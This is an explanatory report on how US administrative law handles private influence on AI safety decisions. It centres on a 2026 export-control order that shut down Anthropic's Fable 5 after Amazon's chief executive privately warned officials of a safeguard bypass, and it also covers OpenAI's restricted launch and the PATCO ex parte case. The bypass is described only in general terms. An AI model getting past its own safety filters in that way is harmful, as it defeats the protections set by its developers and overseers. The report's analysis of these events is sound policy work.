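# Keeping AI safety decisions on the record and free of undisclosed influence

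## Who decides whether an AI model is safe to release, and what it means to decide on the record

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Before a developer releases one to the public, somebody has to judge whether the harm it could do is a reason to hold it back or limit who may use it. After release, somebody may also have to decide whether to withdraw it. Each of these decisions is a safety determination. In the United States, a handful of federal offices and the developers themselves make these determinations, and companies with money at stake can privately contact the people involved.

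Administrative law, which governs how government agencies act, has dealt with private influence for decades. Its strictest safeguard requires officials to decide "on the record", meaning on material that the affected parties, and later a court, can see. Whether that safeguard or a weaker one applies to a decision about an AI model depends on who makes the decision and what legal form it takes.

### The deciding bodies

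Congress has not created a licence for AI models. The nearest thing to a national procedure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Its provisions on frontier models concern one danger, the use of AI to attack computer systems. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review scheme in consultation with White House offices and the Commerce Department.

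The scheme includes a classified set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and a model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting, among others, the National Cyber Director and the President's assistant for science and technology, who both work in the White House. The rest of the scheme is a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Participating developers can ask whether a model in development meets the threshold. They can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.

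The order has little legal force of its own. Section 3(c) rules out reading it to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and section 5(c) prevents it from creating any right enforceable in court against the government. A developer that disputes a designation, or a firm that sought to become a trusted partner and was not chosen, therefore cannot sue on the order. The order also leaves much unsettled. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that it does not define a covered frontier model. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, in Just Security, points out that it also does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long a model may stay with such partners before public release. Officials completed the framework in August 2026 but, as Conner observed in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), had not published it by mid-October.

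The Commerce Department has only a consultative role in designing this scheme, as the Brennan Center pointed out in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The department's real power is over export controls, which it exercises through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can forbid a company to give foreign nationals access to a model. It used that power against the developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic then withdrew two models from the public altogether.

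The Commerce Department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models under agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do if someone misused it. CAISI can decide what to measure and what to report to the rest of government, but NIST does not describe it as having the power to block a release.

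White House offices can advise on designations and can ask a company to hold back. In late June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. About two weeks later the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, treats these events, which came straight after the action against Anthropic, as licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation, from the other side of American politics, reaches much the same verdict in *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI's statement is good evidence that officials made the request, but it doesn't show what they would have done if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI did have reason to avoid refusing, because it had just seen Anthropic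 lose two products.

If no agency intervenes, the developer alone decides whether to release a model. A company safety board, meaning any committee, trust or officer inside an AI developer with a say over whether a model is safe to release, can hold back a model or allow its release, within the powers the company has given it. Because the federal review is voluntary, the Brennan Center reads the order as leaving developers free, at least on paper, to release a model over the government's objections.

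### Rules, orders and records

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets default procedures for federal agencies and for court review of their actions. It applies only to US government authorities, so it does not cover a company's safety board. Its requirements depend first on whether an agency is making a rule or deciding a case.

In rulemaking, an agency sets a general rule for the future, usually by publishing a proposal and taking comments on it. A regulation requiring every developer to test its models for hacking ability before release would be a rule. In adjudication, an agency makes a decision about a particular party, such as an order that one developer must keep one model off the market. *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide to the statute by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, places licensing decisions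 under adjudication. The statute itself, in the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, defines a licence broadly to include any approval or "other form of permission", and licensing includes suspending, withdrawing or attaching conditions to one. If Congress ever required permission to release a model, each decision to grant or revoke it would be an adjudication.

The boundary between rulemaking and adjudication is somewhat unclear. The APA's definition of a rule includes statements of "particular applicability", and Harrington and Sheffner (2021), in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, describe a case in which a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate a single company by rule, without a trial-type hearing, because many other people had an interest in the outcome. An agency might try the same approach with a testing threshold that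 only one AI model happened to cross.

Proceedings are also either formal or informal. A proceeding is formal when a statute requires the agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". The agency must then hold something close to a trial, with evidence and cross-examination, usually before an administrative law judge whose tenure and pay the law protects. Few statutes require this for rules, so nearly all rules go through the informal process of notice and comment, as the imagined testing rule would.

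The export-control penalty process is an example of formal adjudication. The U.S. Code requires notice and a hearing on the record before Commerce can fine a company for breaching an export-control order. The fine can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Another section of the same statute exempts nearly every other export-control function from the APA's procedures and its provisions on court review. A company is therefore entitled to a trial-type hearing on the penalty for defying an order to cut off access to a model, but if it obeys, the APA gives it no right to a hearing on the order.

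Informal adjudication covers decisions about a particular party for which no statute requires a trial-type hearing. According to ACUS, it is by far the most common form of government action, and the APA prescribes "virtually no procedures" for it. In a 2023 recommendation, ACUS listed licences, bank regulation and national security among the matters that agencies often decide this way. These proceedings typically have no cross-examination, no ban on private contacts and no separation of functions, which would keep staff who investigate or argue a case away from those who decide it. Harrington and Sheffner write that parties still have the right to bring a lawyer, appear before the agency and learn the grounds for a refusal, and that courts are presumed able to review the final decision. Constitutional due process also requires minimum procedures where the government takes away liberty or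 property. Courts may not require further procedures merely because they would be fairer.

An order about one AI model would fall into this category unless Congress provided otherwise. A statute that simply called for a hearing on the record might not be enough to change that, because the APA exempts from its formal requirements any decision that rests solely on "inspections, tests, or elections", and any military or foreign affairs function. A licensing decision based entirely on benchmark scores could fall under the exemption for tests. The government could invoke the military exemption for a determination by the NSA, which is part of the defence department.

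A docket is the file, normally public, of submissions and documents in a proceeding. For the testing rule, it would hold the proposal, the developers' comments and any studies people sent in. The administrative record is the material that was before the agency when it decided, and a reviewing court works from it. For an order against one model, the record might consist of test results, the developer's replies and a warning from a competitor, even if there was never a public docket. In a formal proceeding, officials must decide on the record in the strict sense, with the transcript, exhibits and filed papers as the only basis for the decision. In an informal proceeding, they may use what they learned elsewhere, but a court will see it only if somebody wrote it down and included it in the record.

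### Private contacts and their neighbours

An ex parte communication is a message to or conversation with a decision-maker about the substance of a pending decision, off the public record and without notice to the other parties. The APA's definition excludes requests for status reports, so a developer's lawyer may call an agency to ask when it will rule. The rules cover contacts from interested persons, meaning anyone with a greater stake in the proceeding than the general public, including competitors, officials and advocacy groups.

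The term "ex parte" comes from the courtroom and suits rulemaking less well, because a rulemaking doesn't have opposing sides in the way a lawsuit does. The Administrative Conference of the United States acknowledged this in its 2014 recommendation on the subject and defined the term more loosely, to cover any communication between agency staff and interested persons that concerns the substance of a current or expected rule and isn't put in the docket when it happens.

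Suppose an agency is deciding whether developer A may release a model, and the head of a rival, B, telephones the deciding official to describe a dangerous flaw in it. If A never hears of the call, it is an ex parte communication, even if the flaw is real and B is sincere. If B had filed the same warning in the docket with notice to A, it would still be lobbying in the ordinary sense of trying to sway the government, but it would not be ex parte. B's campaign in Congress for stricter testing laws is also lobbying but not ex parte, because no agency decision is pending there. Bribery requires exchanging something valuable for an official act, and it is a crime even when done openly. A conflict of interest arises from the official's own position, such as owning shares in B. The usual remedy is for the official to step aside, as ACUS recommends both for financial conflicts and for anyone whom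 others might reasonably regard as partial. Ethics rules alone do not solve the problem, because a telephone call can still sway an official who owns no shares and has taken no bribe.

### The case for and against

Private contact with officials is lawful in much of government and often useful. A federal appeals court wrote in 1977 that such contact is proper as long as it does not frustrate court review or raise serious questions of fairness. ACUS cites that passage with approval, and the preamble to its 2014 recommendation describes both the benefits and the risks of private contact.

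One harm is unequal access. Officials cannot meet everyone who asks, and some groups get meetings more easily than others, or appear to. In AI policy the inequality is partly built in, because Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to design the voluntary framework with AI developers and, as the Just Security analysis notes, mentions no other group. A second harm is that information given in private goes untested. The flaw B reports may be one that A fixed last week, or one that every comparable model shares, and an official who hears only from B cannot know. A third harm arises in court. If the call decided the matter but the record contains only test scores, judges will review a justification that was not the real one. ACUS adds that the mere possibility of hidden information damages confidence in the process, even when nothing improper has occurred.

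However, people speak more frankly in person than in a filing, and they want to feel heard. Some facts will reach the government privately or not at all. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) accepts that private talks may be "an indispensable avenue" for getting sensitive information. Frontier models involve such information. Working instructions for defeating a model's safeguards would help attackers if they were in a public docket, and no developer would post an unprotected version of its model there for comment. ACUS also acknowledges that disclosing late information and reopening a comment period can delay a proceeding significantly, and a dangerous flaw in a model already on the market may need a faster response.

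Officials can get most of these benefits and avoid most of the harms by accepting the information and disclosing afterwards that they received it. For example, an official can take an urgent call, act on it, tell the affected company the same day and file a summary that leaves out the dangerous detail. This is harder when the secret detail is the reason for the decision, because the company cannot answer it without seeing it.

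ACUS was also writing about general rules, where it wanted contacts to stay fairly free. It accepted that agencies may need a stricter approach in proceedings where private parties make conflicting claims to a valuable privilege. A decision on whether one company may sell its newest model while its competitors go on selling theirs looks much more like such a proceeding than like a general rule. Yet the default protections for such decisions are thin, as the table shows. It lists the protections that apply to each kind of decision when no other statute, regulation or company rule adds more.

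| Kind of decision, with an AI example | Chance to respond | Ban on private contacts | Separation of functions | Exclusive record | Court review under the APA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal adjudication: revoking a release licence under a statute that demands a hearing on the record | Trial-type hearing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal rulemaking: a testing rule under a similar statute | Trial-type hearing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
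| Informal rulemaking: an ordinary testing rule for all developers | Notice and comment | No | No | No | Yes |
| Informal adjudication: an order about one model | Limited | No | No | No | Usually |
| Export-control order about one model | None under the APA | No | No | No | No |
| Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 | At officials' discretion | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Release decision by a company safety board | None | No | No | No | No |

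## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, from a private call to a worldwide shutdown

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off Anthropic's Fable 5, a commercial AI model already in wide public use. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time export controls had been used this way. Officials acted about a day after the head of Amazon phoned to warn them of a weakness in the model, and they published neither the warning nor their reasons. The public knows of the episode mainly from Anthropic's statements, leaked letters and reporters' anonymous sources, so the accounts conflict in places.

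### From the launch to the reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the version for general use, with filters to block dangerous requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

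Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In February the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which shut its models out of military work, after it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A second quarrel concerned an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic got approval to share the model with 111 organisations and later disclosed about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

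If that is right, Amazon's warning mattered less than it first appeared. However, Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post relied on anonymous sources and that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper.

Within two days of the launch, Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call that White House officials had scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

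It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called between Thursday evening and Friday morning, while GeekWire's count of at least five includes Amazon. Neither names the others. A Reuters source, in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), also described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns.

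An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the ultimatum came by telephone at 1 p.m. Eastern time. The caller gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead places the start of the 90 minutes at the written order that evening. The earlier time is better supported, since Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the order.

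Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

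Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes its terms, which allowed the entities on an attached list to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July.

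Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the conditions in a letter Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

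### What Amazon had at stake

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic also trains and runs models on Amazon's chips, and Amazon's cloud service sells access to Fable 5. A shutdown would therefore cost Amazon money, which is some reason to think Jassy's concern was sincere.

Amazon had other interests too. It develops its own AI models, and its Bedrock platform sells access to models from several developers. Quartz (2026) reported that two weeks after the shutdown, selected customers could use OpenAI's new model through Bedrock, among other routes. Amazon was also among the first companies in Project Glasswing, so it had seen firsthand what Mythos could do to software like its own.

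These facts would plainly make Amazon an interested person in a formal proceeding, and the rules would require officials to put its message on the public record. They do not establish a motive. Amazon's only public comment was that governments often ask a large cloud provider about security risks, and that it does not share details of those discussions.

### How serious the flaw was

In the administration's account, which White House AI adviser David Sacks posted on X, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort. A source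 familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "rather than dismissing as isolated".

The news site Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the same method, but could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

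Anthropic called the flaw narrow. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that the model's filters block only as a precaution. Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

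These are the most detailed public results, but they come from the company whose product was at stake. Two outside specialists tended to agree with them. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Andrew Morris of GreyNoise Intelligence told the Wall Street Journal that the output was far from dangerous.

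An administration official told Axios that Fable 5 warranted different treatment because no other model had reached the level of Mythos. By that reasoning, a bypass that yields little at first could still be worrying because of what else it might unlock. Anthropic says this bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

The repair partly supports each side. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, so officials were right that the company could fix the problem. But the work took about two weeks, and Anthropic had been given 90 minutes to remove the models.

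### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a Commerce Department notice telling one company that it needs an export licence from now on. Such a letter is confidential and takes effect at once. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that it lets the department avoid the delay of notice and comment, and that Commerce had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

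Lutnick cited two authorities:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)**, a regulation under that act, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

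The second authority helps explain why the press described the letter in two ways. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick feared the models might be diverted in this way. Bloomberg, in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Lutnick named the kind of risk the regulation covers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

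It is doubtful that either authority reaches this far. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers Anthropic controls.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power. Although the military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

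Commerce has possible answers. Rozenshtein, who found the legal framework plausible on its face, suggests that some of a model's outputs could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. The department could also argue that access amounts to release, because foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers, a technique called distillation.

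The Harvard Law Review essay finds both arguments strained. Lutnick's order covered the models themselves, not particular outputs. As for distillation, the export rules exclude a program's machine-readable form from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

### Why nobody had to disclose anything

The APA contains most of the procedural duties that might have applied here, but 50 U.S.C. 4821(a) exempts export-control functions, apart from penalties, from its main sections (551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706). Those sections contain the rules on rulemaking, adjudication, hearings, licensing and court review. The exemption also covers the ban on ex parte communications, which is in section 557.

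Jassy's calls would have been outside the ban even without the exemption, because the ban protects formal proceedings and on 11 June there was no proceeding of any kind about Fable 5. Bessent was therefore free under the APA to hear the warning and pass it on without telling Anthropic or filing a note. The same is true of the other companies' calls.

If Commerce had wanted to control all models above some level of capability, section 553 would ordinarily have required notice and comment. An order against a single company would ordinarily have carried at least the limited protections of an informal adjudication, but the exemption removed both these protections and the notice-and-comment requirement.

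On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the export statute requires before it can control an emerging technology (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(2)(B)). A month later, Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. No court has decided whether he is right about the statute.

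The exemption also covered the negotiations, because lifting a control is an export-control function, just as imposing one is. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with the government and partners including Amazon. Anthropic's customers and other competitors had no right to know what the parties discussed or to comment on the terms. The conditions of the reversal became public because reporters saw Lutnick's letter.

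In an ordinary APA lawsuit, the agency has to produce the administrative record. Anthropic could not bring such a lawsuit because the exemption covers sections 701 to 706. A court can still hear a claim that an agency exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, but such a claim is harder to win. The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone may still request the documents, subject to that act's exceptions for secrets.

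### The customer that sued

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, the US legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion employed developers in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5. It asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. Legion also claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, an argument that did not depend on the APA.

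Legion dropped the case after access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that the real issue was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit ended without a ruling on that issue, and Commerce remains free to send another such letter.

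*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally in its earlier dispute with Anthropic. In her view, officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its own model.

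Lin's ruling concerned the supply-chain label, not the export order, and Sacks has denied any connection between the two disputes. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and a reader of the ruling might reasonably wonder about the motives behind that order. Lin could compare the Pentagon's stated reasons for the label with the evidence, but no judge has done the same for the June order.

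### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a less formal restriction later the same month. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's office and the office for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

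The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners. Quartz reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the model further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed that description, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted", and said the timing and scope of a release are entirely up to the company (*Scoop*, 2026).

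According to the official, the government made no decision about GPT-5.6, so there was nothing to announce or appeal. Yet for nearly two weeks, officials had selected which customers could use the model. Kessler was more frank a week later, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June executive order.

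### Checking the warning

At the same hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's reported call. He would neither confirm nor deny the call. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he said that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for such assessments.

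He may be right. The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so officials could well have had their own findings by 12 June. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency withdrawal, though it is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and CAISI may have been answering a different question in June.

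The four House members had asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the bodies that took part in them, and the results of any tests of other models against the same standard. Amazon was right that the bypass existed, and Anthropic later blocked it. The warning may also have been urgent. But without the evaluations that officials had on 12 June, nobody outside the government can tell whether the warning justified withdrawing one company's model while others that could reportedly do the same things stayed on sale.

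## The ban on private contacts in trial-type proceedings

The strictest American rule against private influence on agencies is section 557(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress added in 1976 through the Government in the Sunshine Act. It bans private contacts about the merits of a formal proceeding, but it did not apply to the June order against Anthropic because of the export-control exemption. A future law on model releases could bring similar decisions under the ban, but the ban has weaknesses even where it applies.

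### What section 557(d) forbids

The National Archives' text of the act forbids an interested person outside the agency to make an ex parte communication "relevant to the merits of the proceeding" to any agency head, administrative law judge or staff member who is involved in the decision or may reasonably be expected to be. Those officials may not make such a communication to an interested person either. Knowingly causing someone else to make the contact is also a breach, so a chief executive cannot avoid the ban by sending a lobbyist.

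The ban begins, at the latest, when the agency gives notice of a hearing. It begins earlier for anyone who already knows that notice is coming, and an agency can choose an earlier date for everyone. Suppose a developer telephones a licensing agency about a flaw in a competitor's model, and the agency responds by scheduling a hearing on whether to revoke the competitor's licence. The call was lawful because the ban had not yet begun, and section 557(d) does not require anyone to record it. Warnings about AI models will often prompt a proceeding in this way. An agency could cover such calls by starting the ban on the day a developer first submits a model for review.

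After a breach, the official who received or made the communication must put it on the public record, along with any replies. The official must include the full text of a letter or email, or a memorandum stating the substance of a conversation.

The agency can also order a party that knowingly broke the ban to show cause why its claim should not fail because of the breach, as far as justice and the policy of the underlying statute allow. Section 556(d), reproduced in *Administrative Practice and Procedure*, an abridged text of the act, lets the agency treat a knowing breach as sufficient grounds for ruling against the party. A developer that privately lobbied for its own licence could lose it for that reason alone.

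Congress expected agencies to dismiss claims in this way only rarely, as Edwards (1982) pointed out in *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. Federal Labor Relations Authority*, the leading judicial opinion on the ban. Agencies can also use this power only against parties. A competitor with no formal role in the case has no claim to lose, and section 557(d) sets no fine for the competitor or for the official who took its call.

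### Who counts as interested, and what they may still ask

Almost anyone with a reason to contact the decision-makers about a case counts as an interested person. According to the House report on the 1976 act, which Edwards quoted, the person need not be a party or have a financial interest. The report excluded only a member of the public who makes a casual or general remark about the case. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), another appeals court applied the ban even to the President and his staff.

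Congress also wanted "relevant to the merits" to be read broadly, covering more than the facts in dispute. It still allowed status requests, other procedural questions and general discussion of an industry. But the House and Senate reports warned that a status request can be an indirect attempt to influence the result, and they told officials to treat doubtful cases as ex parte. If a developer's lawyer asks when an agency will rule on a model and adds that every week of delay helps the company's Chinese competitors, the official should file a note of the call.

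An agency cannot relax these rules just because it finds private information useful. In 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) tried to exempt its market monitors, private experts who watch regional electricity markets for abuse. It argued that they worked much like its own staff and that it needed their information quickly. It would disclose what they told it about a pending case only if it relied on the information. *Electric Power Supply Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Edwards, 2004) rejected the exemption because the act requires disclosure of every prohibited contact, whether or not the agency relies on it.

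An agency that licensed AI models would probably depend on outside laboratories to test them, and those laboratories would be in much the same position as the market monitors. They could still report a dangerous result during a formal case, but the agency would have to tell the developer about it.

### The air traffic controllers' case

Edwards's 1982 opinion, usually called *PATCO v. FLRA*, arose from a strike by federal air traffic controllers. More than 70% of them walked out on 3 August 1981, although federal employees may not lawfully strike. The government fired about 11,000 of them. Their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also filed a charge against their union, PATCO, with the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA). The FLRA's three members had to decide whether PATCO should lose its right to represent the controllers. The case was a formal adjudication, so section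 557(d) applied.

On 13 August the Transportation Secretary, Andrew Lewis, whose department includes the FAA, telephoned two of the members, Henry Frazier and Leon Applewhaite. He told Frazier that he was not calling about the substance of the case, then said that no meaningful settlement talks were under way and that his department would appreciate a quick decision. When Lewis brought up a quick decision with Applewhaite, Applewhaite interrupted to say that the FAA would have to ask for one in writing.

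The FAA did so that afternoon. It wanted to cut the time for objecting to the hearing judge's decision from 25 days to seven, and the members settled on 19. They did not put Lewis's calls on the public record.

Edwards thought they should have done so, but he did not decide whether the calls broke the law. PATCO had been able to answer the FAA's written request, and it could not show that losing six days had hurt it. Chief Judge Spottswood Robinson, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, was more critical. He reasoned that the timetable was itself an issue the members had to decide, so a call urging speed concerned the merits of that issue.

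Robinson also objected to a call that the Undersecretary of Labor, Malcolm Lovell, made to the FLRA's chairman, Ronald Haughton, shortly before the decision. Lovell asked when the decision would come out, which was permissible. He then added, "I hope there won't be anything embarrassing in it."

The most serious contact was a dinner on 21 September between Applewhaite and Albert Shanker, the president of the American Federation of Teachers. The two were friends. Shanker had publicly opposed harsh punishment for PATCO and arranged the dinner to make the same case in person, though he did not tell Applewhaite so beforehand. They spent about the last 15 minutes discussing how the law should punish striking public employees. Shanker said that taking away a union's right to represent its members amounted to "killing a union", and Applewhaite did not stop him.

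That afternoon Applewhaite had told his colleagues that he favoured revoking PATCO's status. Late that night he telephoned Haughton to discuss an approach meant to get the fired controllers their jobs back. For more than two weeks he looked for a compromise with Haughton short of revocation. Haughton would not accept his proposal, and on 9 October Applewhaite went back to supporting revocation. The FLRA announced its decision against PATCO on 22 October.

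The dinner became known only because it alarmed Frazier, who believed that Shanker had threatened to keep Applewhaite from getting future work as an arbitrator. A judge later found that Frazier had misunderstood. Frazier's lawyer went to the authorities, and FBI agents interviewed the members. The Justice Department closed the investigation on 5 November without bringing charges.

PATCO had meanwhile appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. According to the court's first opinion in *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (1982), government lawyers gave the court a sealed declaration about the investigation on 2 December, the day before oral argument. PATCO's lawyers received it late the same day and asked for a postponement about an hour before the argument was due to begin.

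The court heard the argument on schedule but held back its decision. In February it ordered a special hearing into every private approach to the FLRA's members, with an administrative law judge from a different agency presiding. The judge, John Vittone, heard evidence for two weeks in March 1982 from witnesses including the members, Shanker, FBI agents and a White House aide.

Vittone found that the dinner had no effect on the outcome, because Applewhaite's final vote was largely the position he had taken before it. He wrote that any effect lasted at most from 21 September to 9 October. None of the parties disputed this, and the appeals court accepted it. The finding is reasonable, but it depended partly on Haughton not accepting the compromise. If he had, two of the three members would have backed a lighter penalty, and the dinner might have helped bring that about.

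### When a court will undo the decision

An improper contact makes an agency's decision voidable, meaning the decision stands unless a court chooses to set it aside. The court asks whether the contact irrevocably tainted the process and so made the result unfair, either to an innocent party or to the public interest. Edwards listed five considerations, and the table shows how he applied them to the dinner.

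| Consideration | The Shanker dinner |
|---|---|
| How serious the contact was | Ten or fifteen minutes of talk, often in general terms, with no threats or promises |
| Whether it may have influenced the final decision | Vittone found that it had not |
| Whether the party behind the contact benefited | No party did; PATCO, whose cause Shanker supported, lost |
| Whether opponents were unaware of what was said and so could not answer it | Shanker's arguments matched PATCO's own, which the FAA had been able to answer |
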